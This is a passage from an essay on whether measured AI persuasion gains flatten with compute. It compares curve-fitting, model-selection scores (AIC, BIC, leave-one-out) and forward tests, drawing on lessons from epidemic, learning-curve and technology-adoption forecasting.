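Early forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic erred in the same direction. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 forecast of a peak in late October and 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021, the number of cases was at least ten times as high. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, also began with curve fitting. According to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, IHME's forecasters distrusted standard epidemic models because they assumed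 that people mix at random and ignored changes in behaviour. IHME used its fitted curve for public forecasts only from 25 March to 29 April 2020, then switched to a hybrid that added an epidemic model.

A model of the mechanism doesn't remove the uncertainty either. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, built a model of an epidemic under lockdown and fitted it to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. It matched the past closely but gave only a 26% probability that the lockdown would bring about a peak. Its forecasts ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. The peak came around 18 April. Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so this doesn't prove the 26% wrong, but the forecast would have been of little use for predicting the date of the peak.

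Castro and colleagues also show why a bend is weak evidence of a ceiling. In their model, a lockdown bends the curve of infections even if it is too weak to stop the epidemic. In that case, growth slows for a while and then settles into a slower exponential. Even when they fitted the model to noise-free data it had generated, with settings under which the lockdown failed, the forecasts still varied widely and gave a 3% chance that it would succeed.

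The persuasion curve could bend in the same misleading way if the early gains from basic competence ran out while slower gains continued. Data from only the slowdown would look much like the start of a ceiling.

### A line and a ceiling at the size of the persuasion data

A worked example shows how hard it is to see a ceiling in data like those on persuasion. Let x be the logarithm of compute to base 10, with x = 0 in the middle of the measured range, so that each step of 1 is a tenfold increase. The experiments cover four tenfold steps, from x = −2 to x = 2. Compare these curves:

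line: y = 6 + 1.6x

log-logistic: y = 12 / (1 + e^(−0.533x))

Both curves pass through 6 points at x = 0 with a slope of 1.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the slope Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversations. The ceiling of 12 comes from their estimate for messages, so the example does not match either data set exactly.

| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 (frontier) | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
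| Line | 2.8 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 10.8 | 12.4 |
| Log-logistic | 3.1 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| Difference | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The curves differ by at most 0.3 points within the measured range, by 0.8 points at ten times the largest measured compute, and by 1.7 points at a hundred times. An S-curve is straightest around its inflection point, so data centred there are the hardest to tell from a line.

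An analyst would find the straight line and the log-logistic curve even closer, because the line has to be fitted to the data. If the log-logistic curve is correct, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 1.52 and stays within about 0.1 points of the curve over the fitted range. The forecasts then differ by 0.6 points one step beyond that range and by 1.3 points two steps beyond.

Real models scatter around any curve by much more than 0.1 points. Among the ten uniformly tuned models in the first conversation experiment, effects ranged from about 1 to 9 points and compute explained about 90% of the variation, which leaves a scatter of a little under 1 point. Commercial models scatter more because their post-training differs. Recruiting more participants reduces the measurement error for each model, but not the real differences between models of the same scale.

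The next table estimates how many models researchers would need for an 80% chance of detecting the bend at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes that the models are spread evenly over the range, that they scatter independently around the log-logistic curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the range grows only at the top. The times assume that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates.

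| Tenfold steps of compute covered | Frontier effect as a share of the ceiling | Models needed | Years until compute gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | about 4,700 | 0 |
| 5 | 83% | about 670 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 89% | about 150 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 94% | about 55 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 96% | about 30 | 5.7 |

The conversation experiments covered nearly five tenfold increases in compute with 17 models, and the message experiment covered somewhat less than four with 24. With samples of this size, researchers could detect a ceiling like the one in the example only when frontier models had almost reached it. Widening the range of compute helps far more than adding models. Going from four tenfold increases to six reduces the number of models needed to detect the ceiling by a factor of about 30.

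The number of models needed depends heavily on the scatter and on the position of the inflection point. If the scatter were 0.5 points instead of 1, researchers would need a quarter as many models, or about 40 over six steps, which is why it helps to train every model in the same way. If the four tenfold steps started at the inflection point instead of straddling it, about 270 models would be enough instead of 4,700. The example is therefore close to a worst case for four steps, but even 270 is more than ten times as many models as anyone has tested.

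A ceiling does not always lower the forecast over the next few steps. A log-logistic curve that has a ceiling of 20 and matches the line's height and slope at x = 0 reaches 13.3 points at x = 4, above the line's 12.4. Its inflection point lies just beyond the measured range, so the curve is still getting steeper at today's frontier.

### What outside knowledge can add

Forecasters can predict much better if they know the ceiling from something other than the curve. For example, an epidemic can't infect more people than the population contains. In simple epidemic models, the disease begins to recede after infecting a share of the population equal to 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R₀ is 3, that share is two-thirds. Sandberg and colleagues agree that this knowledge helps, but note that the formula assumes random mixing and that estimates of R₀ are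 uncertain early in an outbreak, when a forecast is most useful.

In his best-known success, a forecast of oil production in the continental United States, Hubbert took the total amount of recoverable oil from separate estimates and used the curve only for the timing. He tried two totals. The larger one gave a peak in 1970, 14 years after the forecast, and production did peak that year, but the smaller one gave the wrong date. Production then declined more slowly than the symmetric curve implied, and fracking, a technique for extracting oil from dense rock, later lifted it above the 1970 level. A sound estimate of the ceiling gave him only the right date for a peak under the technology of the time.

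Knowledge of the mechanism can also locate the inflection point. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* studied the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016. Estimates of the final number of cases stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the inflection point. Mosquitoes spread Zika, and their numbers fall from May each year, so the inflection point probably came before May. When the analysts fixed its date in advance, the estimate improved as the assumed date approached the real one, so the quality of the forecast depended on the quality of this outside knowledge.

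Some forecasts have also predicted a turning point without such help. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* describes a forecast completed on 10 April 2022 that correctly put the turning point on 13 April. But that was only three days ahead, and growth may already have been visibly slowing when the forecast was made. It is also a single forecast, and people have more reason to publish a forecast that succeeded than one that failed.

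In the persuasion example, knowing the ceiling would make the forecast more precise. Suppose researchers test 20 models spread evenly over the four tenfold steps, with a scatter of 1 point. A straight line fitted to them forecasts the score two steps beyond the frontier with a standard error of about 0.8 points. If the researchers know that the curve is log-logistic with a ceiling of 12, the standard error falls to about 0.35. But this gain comes entirely from information outside the data. If they assume a ceiling of 12 and the true ceiling is 16, the forecast will be too low, even though its standard error is small.

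Nobody has comparable knowledge about persuasion. The ceiling for conversations is probably between 16 points, which the most persuasive ones have already reached, and 50 points, the limit of the agreement scale. To narrow that range, a forecaster has little except theories of how strongly people resist persuasion.

Experiments could narrow that range without extrapolating from compute. Researchers could keep the participants and issues fixed and search for the most persuasive messages, using human experts, several AI models, and reward models that pick the best of many drafts. The largest effect found would set a minimum for the ceiling. If very different methods levelled off at about the same effect, that would be evidence of a limit in the listeners. If only one type of model levelled off, the limit would more likely be in that model.

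## Whether the best-fitting curve forecasts best

Without outside knowledge of the ceiling, forecasters usually choose the curve that fits the data best. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for single messages, and the log-logistic curve, with its ceiling of about 12 points, scored better than four others. But the scores they used measure how well a curve describes models inside the measured range, not how well it forecasts larger ones. The scores also differ much less between curves when the analyst treats the AI models rather than their readers as the sample.

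### What AIC and BIC estimate

Both scores start from the likelihood, the probability that a fitted curve gives to the data that the researchers observed. The analyst picks the parameters that make this probability as high as possible, and each score then adds its penalty for extra parameters:

AIC = −2 × ln(maximum likelihood) + 2p

BIC = −2 × ln(maximum likelihood) + p × ln n

Here p is the number of estimated parameters, including one for the amount of noise, and n is the number of observations. *Multimodel Inference* (Burnham and Anderson, 2004) recommends using AICc unless n is more than about 40 times p. AICc corrects AIC for small samples by adding 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1).

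AIC estimates how well a fitted curve would describe new data if the researchers repeated the study. The curve would give the new data some probability, and the true distribution would, on average, give them a higher one. The average gap between the logarithms of these probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler information loss, and the curve with the lowest AIC has the lowest estimated loss. Hirotugu Akaike showed that the maximum log-likelihood overstates a curve's fit to new data by about p, the number of fitted parameters, which is why AIC includes a penalty of 2p. His derivation treats the old and new data as independent samples from the same distribution. For persuasion, the new data would be new readers' responses to messages from models of the same sizes, so AIC does not estimate the error for a model a hundred times larger.

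BIC approximates the probability that a Bayesian who began by considering every curve equally likely would assign to each one after seeing the data. As data accumulate, it selects the simplest of the candidates closest to the truth, which Burnham and Anderson call the "quasi-true" model because the best of a set can still be wrong. Closeness here is also measured against the distribution that produced the data. If two curves agree throughout the measured range and separate beyond it, BIC can't show which will be right later, and will favour the one with fewer parameters.

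Analysts still use these scores to decide the shape of scaling curves. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) uses AICc to compare four formulas for neural network error, and selects a smoothly broken power law.

Raw scores are hard to interpret, so analysts often convert them into Akaike weights, which add up to 1 across the candidate curves:

weight of curve i = exp(−Δᵢ/2) ÷ the sum of exp(−Δ/2) over all the curves

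Δ is the difference between a curve's AIC and the lowest AIC in the set. Replacing AIC with BIC gives BIC weights. *AIC model selection using Akaike weights* (Wagenmakers and Farrell, 2004) works through an invented data set of 240 observations. Under AIC, a model with three parameters gets 61% of the weight and one with two parameters gets 22%. Under BIC, the three-parameter model gets 31% and the two-parameter model gets 64%. The paper also notes that the weights would change with a different sample.

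### The scores for single messages

The table gives the scores that Hackenburg and colleagues published for their five curves, with the weights that follow from them.

| Curve | p | AIC | AIC weight | BIC | BIC weight | Leave-one-model-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 4 | 187,905.62 | 79.8% | 187,937.14 | 53.1% | 1.40 |
| Logistic | 4 | 187,908.47 | 19.2% | 187,939.99 | 12.8% | 1.39 |
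| Log-linear | 3 | 187,915.05 | 0.7% | 187,938.68 | 24.6% | 1.47 |
| Power law | 3 | 187,916.95 | 0.3% | 187,940.59 | 9.5% | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | 3 | 188,001.05 | 0.0% | 188,024.69 | 0.0% | 3.17 |

The log-linear curve, for example, trails the log-logistic by 9.43 on AIC. Its relative likelihood is exp(−9.43/2), or 0.009. The five relative likelihoods add up to 1.253, so its weight is 0.7%.

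The two curves without a ceiling together get about 1% of the weight under AIC and about 34% under BIC. The data and fitted curves are the same, and only the penalty for the extra parameter differs. The log-logistic curve improves the likelihood term by 11.4 compared with the log-linear curve. AIC subtracts 2 for the extra parameter, which leaves a lead of 9.4, while BIC subtracts 9.9, which leaves a lead of 1.5.

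Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AIC gaps as moderate to substantial, citing the rules of thumb in Burnham and Anderson's article. Under these rules, a curve whose AIC is within 2 of the best has substantial support, one that trails by 4 to 7 has considerably less, and one that trails by more than 10 has essentially none. The log-linear curve almost falls into the last group on AIC, but it is well within the first on BIC.

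Burnham and Anderson prefer AIC, and they show what that preference assumes. Akaike weights equal the weights a Bayesian would get from BIC after starting with unequal odds, which depend on n and p. In this data set, each S-curve would start with odds of about 51 to 1 over each curve without a ceiling. Burnham and Anderson defend such odds by arguing that real effects are rarely exactly zero, so larger samples can support more detailed models. *Model weights and the foundations of multimodel inference* (2006) objects that the odds implied by AIC heavily favour complex models, and recommends BIC weights with starting odds that the analyst chooses openly. The objection is strong in the persuasion case, because a forecaster who reads the 1% as the probability that there is no ceiling has accepted odds of about 51 to 1 against that possibility before looking at any data.

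Saturating growth, which also has a ceiling, did far worse than the others, probably more because of the set-up than because of the ceiling. The researchers fitted the curves to average agreement on the 0 to 100 scale, and a saturating-growth curve has to climb to that level from zero. Suppose agreement averages 50 for readers of a 70-million-parameter model and approaches 60 for the largest models. A saturating-growth curve through those values reaches 58.8 by 700 million parameters, so nearly all of the rise happens in the first tenfold increase in model size. The data show a much more gradual rise.

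### Readers or models as the sample

The analysis's sample size can be calculated from the published AIC and BIC scores, because BIC minus AIC equals p × (ln n − 2), where p is the number of parameters and n is the sample size. For the log-logistic curve, the difference is 31.52 and p is 4, so ln n is 9.88 and n is about 19,500. The three-parameter curves give the same n. This matches the number of participants who read an AI-written message, which was three-quarters of the 25,982.

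However, the curve's shape depends on only 24 AI models, so treating readers as independent makes the scores overconfident. We can infer from the AIC values that individual ratings vary around the fitted curve with a standard deviation of about 30 points. Each of the four largest models had about 2,400 readers, so chance differences between readers would shift a model's average by only about 0.6 points. But the preregistered analysis found true differences between models of the same size, with a standard deviation of 0.98 points, and between individual messages, with a standard deviation of 3.42 points. Together these add about 1.2 points of scatter to an average over 30 messages, which extra readers can't remove.

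The variance of the averages for the four largest models is almost five times the value assumed in the likelihood. For the fourteen smallest models, which had fewer readers, it is about one and a half times the assumed value.

A rough correction is to divide the likelihood term by the average inflation, which is about 3.3 when weighted by readers. Some of the penalties can then use 24 as the sample size.

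| Method | Weight on the two curves without a ceiling |
|---|---|
| AIC, with readers treated as independent | 1% |
| BIC, with readers treated as independent | 34% |
| AIC, corrected for scatter between models | 33% |
| AICc, corrected, with n = 24 | 44% |
| BIC, corrected, with n = 24 | 47% |

The correction reduces the log-logistic curve's AIC lead over the log-linear from 9.4 to about 1.5. The correction is crude, because it uses one factor in place of several and the true scatter between models is uncertain. Across the 95% interval for that scatter, the corrected lead ranges from about 5 to slightly below zero. If GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus have 1.7 trillion parameters, the published leads of 15 to 25 would shrink to roughly 3 to 6.

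The S-curves are still ahead on most of these calculations, so the evidence favours a bend. But a forecaster should put the odds of a bend closer to two to one, or even odds, than to a hundred to one. Refitting all five curves with separate terms for models and messages, as the preregistered analysis did for the straight line, would give a better answer than any correction.

### What leaving one model out tests

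A leave-one-model-out test avoids the problem of counting readers, because it removes all of a model's readers at once. *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) describes this approach of leaving out one group at a time as a way to account for hierarchical data.

On this test, the logistic curve is marginally the best, and the log-logistic and log-linear curves miss by 1.40 and 1.47 points. The scatter calculated above may explain why the scores are so close. If the errors are average absolute misses, even the correct curve would miss by about 1.4 points, because the left-out model's average is noisy. The scores can rule out saturating growth but can barely distinguish the other four curves.

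The test also almost entirely measures interpolation, or prediction between known points. For most of the 24 models, the remaining data include both smaller and larger ones. Leaving out either of the two largest, GPT-4-Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, still leaves the other at the same size, because Hackenburg and colleagues assigned both 300 billion parameters. Only leaving out the smallest model, Pythia-70M, forces the curve to extrapolate, and it extrapolates to a smaller model, whereas a forecaster needs predictions for larger ones.

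For the conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a related score called the expected log predictive density, or ELPD. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, define it as the total log probability density that a fitted model is expected to give to a new data set from the same process. They estimate it by leaving out one observation at a time:

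ELPD ≈ the sum over i of ln p(yᵢ | all the data except yᵢ)

A higher ELPD is better. Unlike a plain average error, ELPD depends on how confident each prediction was. A normal prediction with a standard deviation of 1 point scores −0.9 if it is exactly right and −2.9 if it misses by 2 points. A vaguer prediction, with a standard deviation of 2 points, scores lower if it is exactly right (−1.6) but higher if it misses by 2 points (−2.1).

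In the comparisons described earlier, the flexible curve led the straight line by 2.48 among the uniformly tuned models, with a standard error of 1.33. That lead is nearly two standard errors, but the standard error is doubtful. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020) finds that the usual estimate of it is often too small. The paper reports problems when the models make similar predictions, when there are few observations, and when outliers don't fit any of the models. The first two conditions clearly apply to a line and a gentle curve fitted to 12 estimates. In the paper's simulated regressions with 128 observations and two nearly equivalent models, the estimated and true differences were strongly negatively correlated. The 2.48 lead is therefore only weak support for the bend.

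This test hardly extrapolates either. The uniformly tuned models include two versions of Llama with 405 billion parameters, whose compute differs by only 4%, so a curve fitted without one is still fitted to the other. Among all the models, Grok-3 has the most estimated compute, about 2.2 times that of GPT-4.5, the next largest. Leaving out Grok-3 therefore tests a forecast over about a doubling of compute, whereas the published forecasts extend over factors of 10 and 100.

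### Good fits with different forecasts

Forecasts can diverge even when everyone agrees on the formula. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied the standard equation for the loss of language models:

loss = E + A₁N^(−α₁) + A₂D^(−α₂)

N is the model's parameter count, D is the number of training tokens, and E is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, like a ceiling on an ability. Analysts usually estimate the curve's five parameters by starting a search from many initial guesses and keeping the best fit.

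On an invented data set, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that both scored within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the largest training compute, the two fits' estimates of the compute a developer would need to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four published data sets, they looked for fits at least as good as the one the standard search returned, and the estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this difference came from poor searching, because the standard fits scored between 2% and 180% worse than the minimum. But better searching does not remove the problem, since both fits to the invented data set were already close to the best possible score.

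They call this the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for cases in which very different models explain the same data about equally well. To address it, they use an algorithm that divides the possible parameter values into boxes, calculates the best score that any fit in each box could achieve, and discards the boxes that can't contain a nearly optimal fit. It then reports the highest and lowest forecasts among all the nearly optimal fits. The persuasion curves have fewer parameters, but their data are much noisier than measurements of loss. Reporting only one fitted log-logistic curve and its forecast of a 1.25-point gain hides the same kind of ambiguity.

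### Forward tests

A forward test, such as the one that Caballero and colleagues ran on their broken power law, checks the thing that a forecaster wants to know, because it scores each curve at larger scales than those used to fit it. With a moving cut-off, the steps are:

1. Sort the models by scale and choose a cut-off.
2. Fit every candidate curve to the models below the cut-off.
3. Forecast the models above it, and record each error together with the distance from the cut-off in tenfold steps.
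4. Raise the cut-off and repeat.
5. Compare the curves separately at each distance, since the best curve one step ahead may not be the best two steps ahead.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) applies a simple version of this test to hundreds of scaling laws. For each family of models, it sets aside the largest size, fits the law to the rest, and reports the average error as a percentage of the true loss. It skips families with fewer than three models. For persuasion, errors in percentage points would work better, because the smallest models have effects close to zero, so even small errors would be large as percentages.

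The Llama 3 models in the conversation experiments allow a small test of forecasting. A log-linear curve through the results for the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters predicts a gain of 2.2 points for the model with 405 billion. The actual gain was 0.8 points, although, as noted earlier, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

Larger forward tests on the present data would also be weak. If the fourteen smallest models in the message experiment were spread evenly between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, with the scatter calculated above, a straight line fitted to them would forecast the effect of a 300-billion-parameter model with a standard error of about 2.3 points. The rival curves differ by much less than that inside the measured range. Only four of the 24 models have more than 40 billion parameters, so tests with different cut-offs would reuse the same four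 models, and their results would not be independent.

Two of those four are the commercial models, so a curve could forecast best in this test because OpenAI's post-training was good, then do worse than other curves on the next model. Testing a longer forecast also leaves less data to fit. The message data span about 3.6 tenfold steps, so testing a forecast over two steps means fitting the curve to models in the lowest 1.6, where many messages failed because they were incoherent or off topic. Gains there may have quite different causes from gains at the frontier.

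Despite these weaknesses, forward tests are worth running because they show a curve's errors in predicting larger models. A leave-one-model-out test can give a curve a reassuring score without checking those predictions.

### How often the right curve wins

Simulations can show how often fit statistics identify the correct curve, because the researchers know which curve produced the data. In *Technological Forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) collected 29 models that the literature recommended for forecasting the spread of new technologies and sorted them into three classes by the timing of the inflection point. They chose among the models by fit and stability, then tested the forecasts on simulated data. A class of plausible models was easier to identify than the single best model, so they recommended combining forecasts. The combined forecasts tended to be more accurate than those of individual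 models.

The persuasion scores fit this pattern. They rule out saturating growth, but two S-curves and two curves without a ceiling remain possible, so the scores are little help to a forecaster who needs to know whether a ceiling exists.

The earlier worked example, which compared a straight line with a log-logistic curve, gives a rough success rate for AIC on data like these. With 24 models and a scatter of 1 point around the curve, AIC would pick the log-logistic curve about as often as the table shows.

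| Tenfold steps of compute covered | AIC picks the log-logistic curve when it is true | AIC picks it when the line is true |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 16% |
| 5 | 21% | 16% |
| 6 | 39% | 16% |
| 7 | 67% | 16% |
| 8 | 86% | 16% |

With four steps of data, AIC picks the line about five times in six whether or not the true trend has a ceiling, because the curve's slightly better fit seldom outweighs the penalty for its extra parameter. The example is close to a worst case, but it shows that AIC's choice of the line in a small study is weak evidence against a ceiling.

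The number of data points can also determine which curve is selected. *Model selection for identifying power-law scaling* (2015) reports a simulation in which AICc and BIC both selected a straight line on logarithmic axes every time when there were 20 points. With 99 points, AICc selected the line in 0.2% of cases and BIC in 16.6%. The persuasion studies have 17 and 24 models, much closer to 20 than to 99.

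### Evidence from learning curves

Machine-learning researchers have tested many formulas on learning curves, which show how a system's error changes as it gets more training examples. These curves resemble scaling curves and are easy to produce in large numbers. The survey *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes the type of curve that fits best, which helps a researcher understand the data, from the type that predicts best, which is the one to extrapolate. It adds that most of the formulas in use have no theoretical motivation.

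The evidence on which formula extrapolates best is mixed. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review by Viering and Loog, finds that studies often favour a power law with an offset, in which error falls towards a fixed level. In one comparison, this type of curve also extrapolated best overall. But three studies found more compelling evidence of departures from a power law. One found exponential curves for problems with yes-or-no inputs and power laws for problems with continuous ones. The study that the review calls probably the most extensive found that power laws often fitted well but were not clearly better than some alternatives.

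The offset makes these curves more like a curve with a ceiling than like the plain power law in the persuasion table. That doesn't show which curve suits persuasion, because the reasons for a floor are different. A classifier's error may have a floor because some examples can't be classified correctly from the available information.

The Learning Curves Database (LCDB) provides a larger body of evidence. Its first version identified four-parameter formulas as the best for interpolation. But *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) reports that, for choosing between algorithms, existing formulas often fail to beat the much simpler strategy of picking whichever algorithm is ahead at the last observed point. A good fit may therefore add nothing to the forecaster's decision. This result doesn't show that the formulas' numerical forecasts are useless, because choosing the better of two algorithms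 is easier than forecasting a level of performance.

The new version covers 265 data sets and measures each curve at four times as many training sizes as the old one. Yan and colleagues looked for ill-behaved curves, in which the error rises with more data or the returns to data do not steadily diminish. They counted a violation only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the many pairs of points compared. About 14% of curves had a violation, almost twice the earlier estimate.

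The failure rate depends heavily on the type of system. It was 1.5% for decision trees, 27.9% for a basic type of neural network and 58.1% for one version of the support vector machine, an older method of classification. Standard formulas fitted the irregular curves significantly less well, because most of them can't bend the wrong way. The old database had missed some of the irregularities because its successive training sizes differed by about 41%, compared with 9% in the new one. In the message experiment, no model lies between 72 billion parameters and the assumed 300 billion, a gap of more than 300%, so a dip or jump in that range would go undetected.

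The LCDB result on the last observed point suggests a baseline for persuasion forecasts that assumes the next model will be exactly as persuasive as the largest one measured. In the small test on the Llama models, this baseline missed by 0.8 points, while the log-linear curve missed by 1.4.

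## What forecasts of technology adoption got right and wrong

Persuasion researchers have tested too few AI models for a good forward test, but people who study how new products spread have run such tests for decades. They usually fit an S-curve to the share of people or firms that have adopted something, such as the telephone or a new kind of seed. Simple S-curves have tended to forecast adoption better than complicated ones, but analysts often set the ceiling too low when they estimate it from early data.

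### From hybrid corn to the Bass model

The standard example is hybrid corn, which yields about 15% to 20% more than the varieties it replaced. Iowa farmers planted it on 6% of their corn acreage in 1935 and on 90% in 1940, while southern farmers started years later and switched more slowly. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted a separate logistic curve to each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts. It summarized each area's history by the date when hybrids reached 10% of the acreage, the speed of the switch, and the ceiling on hybrids' share.

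Griliches had reason to expect an S-curve because no area can plant more than 100% of its corn acreage with hybrids. The supply of seed could grow exponentially, but adoption has to slow as the remaining acreage shrinks. He chose the logistic because it was easy to fit and hardly differed from a cumulative normal curve, and he did not argue that it was better than other S-curves. He called it "a summary device, perhaps somewhat more sophisticated than a simple average".

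He also set the ceilings by eye. If P is the share planted with hybrids, K is the ceiling and t is time, the logistic formula becomes a straight line:

ln(P/(K − P)) = a + bt

Griliches plotted each area's data on special graph paper and tried different ceilings (K) until the points lay roughly on a line. The fits were excellent, but they did not test whether the curve could forecast, because he had chosen each ceiling to fit data that already ran from about 5% to 95% of it.

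Others soon put S-curves to that use. *Logistic Substitution Model and Technological Forecasting* (2009) recounts how Edwin Mansfield modelled the rate at which firms follow an innovator in 1961, and how J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry later modelled one technology replacing another. In Fisher and Pry's model, the ratio of the new technology's market share, f, to the old one's grows exponentially:

f/(1 − f) = e^(b(t − t₀))

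Here t₀ is the date when the new technology has half the market. Suppose its share rises from 1% to 10% in ten years. The ratio of its share to the old technology's share has grown 11-fold, from 1/99 to 1/9. The model has this ratio grow by the same factor every ten years, so after ten more years it will be 11/9, which is a share of 55%. Ten years after that, the share will be 93%. Two measurements are enough to forecast the whole curve because the model assumes the new technology will eventually take the entire market.

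Frank Bass's 1969 model adds a description of why people adopt. As Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2017) present it, the chance that someone who has not yet adopted will do so now is p + qX/m, where X is the number of adopters so far and m is the number who will ever adopt. The innovation coefficient p measures influences from outside the group of adopters, such as advertising. The imitation coefficient q measures the influence of people who have already adopted. Multiplying by the number of people still to adopt gives

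new adopters = (p + qX/m) × (m − X)

The table shows a forecast for a market of 100 potential buyers, using the example values p = 0.03 and q = 0.40 from *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch*.

| Period | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New adopters | 3.0 | 5.4 | 8.7 | 11.3 | 11.5 | 10.7 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| All adopters so far | 3.0 | 12.5 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 61.2 | 71.9 | 87.6 | 95.4 |

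In the first period, nobody has adopted yet, so outside influence accounts for all 3 buyers. Imitation then drives most sales, which peak in period 8. If p were 0.005 with the same q, sales would peak in period 13, because there would be fewer early adopters to imitate.

With these values, multiplying out the brackets gives 3 + 0.37X − 0.004X² new adopters in each period, where X is the number of existing adopters. Only the last term slows growth. An analyst who estimated its coefficient as 0.005 instead of 0.004 would put the ceiling at 81 buyers instead of 100. For the same number of existing adopters, the two versions differ by only about 0.2 new buyers in period 4, but by 2.5 in period 8, when sales are already at their peak.

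### Ceilings that rise as the data arrive

Analysts who fit the Bass model to sales often have to estimate the market ceiling, m, along with p and q. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) noticed in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* that the estimated ceiling in such studies is often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed, so the market seems almost saturated wherever the data stop.

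Van den Bulte and Lilien refitted the model to data on twelve innovations, adding later observations each time. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, p rose by 15% and q fell by 10%. If the same relationship held while the number of adopters doubled, the estimated ceiling would rise by about 40%.

Some of this drift could reflect real changes in the markets, such as population growth or changes in economic conditions and marketing. To check, Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated sales from the Bass model and fitted the same model to them. The estimates drifted by about the same amounts even though the formula was exactly right, because the data varied too little to pin down all the parameters. The bias depended on the noise, the number of data points and how far the last observation fell short of the true ceiling. In conditions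 typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling can be 20% too low and q 30% too high.

The persuasion data have the same weaknesses. If the 12-point ceiling for single messages were 20% too low, the true ceiling would be 15 points. The bias could well differ in size for persuasion, since Van den Bulte and Lilien measured it for a different formula and for sales over time. But they found it in a simulation with no real consumers, so it isn't limited to markets.

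When Van den Bulte and Lilien made the model's curve more flexible by adding free parameters, its estimates for six innovations drifted even more as data arrived.

The estimated ceiling is not always too low, however. *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates* describes simulations with a generalization of the Bass model and an analysis of 12 real data sets. When adoption peaked earlier and tailed off more slowly than the Bass model allows, the estimated ceiling fell as more data arrived. Raising every estimated ceiling by 20% would therefore make some of them less accurate.

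### Simple curves against flexible ones

The clearest comparison of forecasts is *Forecasting with growth curves* (Meade and Islam, 1995), which fitted 17 growth curves to telephone ownership in 15 countries and scored their forecasts on the last 10 or 11 years. Curves with two or three parameters, such as the logistic and the Gompertz, forecast best. This is good evidence for simple curves because the test covered a whole decade, but landline telephones spread slowly and left a long record to fit.

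Trappey and Wu (2008), in *An evaluation of the time-varying extended logistic, simple logistic, and Gompertz models*, argue that simple curves suit short-lived products less well. A telephone series may run for 30 years and show its inflection point clearly, whereas a new phone model may be obsolete before the point appears. They compared the logistic and Gompertz curves with one whose ceiling changes over time:

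y = (1 − d·e^(−ct)) / (1 + a·e^(−bt))

One study used 22 data sets from Taiwan, including washing machines, broadband and flat-screen televisions, and held back the last five observations of each to test the forecasts. It reports that a curve with a moving ceiling fitted short-lived products 70% better than two simpler curves.

This contradicts the telephone result less than it seems to. The five observations held back cover little more than a year for most of the short-lived products, so the test could not show whether the ceiling was right in the long run. The simple curves also needed a ceiling in advance, and Trappey and Wu tried several values to find the best fit. When y is a share of the market and c is positive, the ceiling in their own formula approaches 100% over time. The formula therefore assumes a known final limit, which a forecaster of persuasion doesn't have.

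In *Technological Growth-Curves*, Young (1993) developed a procedure for choosing a curve from the characteristics of the data before fitting any. Young sorted a large number of growth series by their characteristics, fitted nine curves to each series, and compared how well the curves forecast each kind. The procedure depends on having many past series with known outcomes, and nobody has these for social capabilities plotted against compute.

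*Technological forecasting models and their applications in capital recovery*, a study of telephone equipment and other industries, compared six growth models on 22 historical cases of growth and on ten telephone companies' replacement of their electromechanical switches. The models that fitted well did not reliably forecast well.

In *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001), Meade and Islam concluded from this literature that no single model is best for every process and that simpler models tend to forecast better. They also found that a model's short-term forecasting accuracy is a good indicator of whether the model is appropriate, which supports running forward tests on persuasion even over one tenfold step of compute.

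Meade and Islam found it hard to beat forecasts that estimate a fixed ceiling from the data, which is surprising given the bias in estimated ceilings. A wrong ceiling adds little error over a few years if the curve is still well below it. The ceiling can instead depend on something else, such as income or prices, but the forecaster then has to predict those as well. Adding a post-training term to the persuasion curve has the same drawback.

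Researchers have kept extending the models anyway. Meade and Islam (2006), in *Modelling and forecasting the diffusion of innovation*, reviewed 25 years of this research, and *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) surveys versions of the Bass model that include prices, successive generations of a product and random variation. Slides by Meade on the website of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, describe pooling data from several countries to make up for short data series on digital mobile phones. Persuasion researchers could similarly pool data from several families of AI models, using the same curve shape for all of them and a separate height for each.

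### Modis's conditions for using an S-curve

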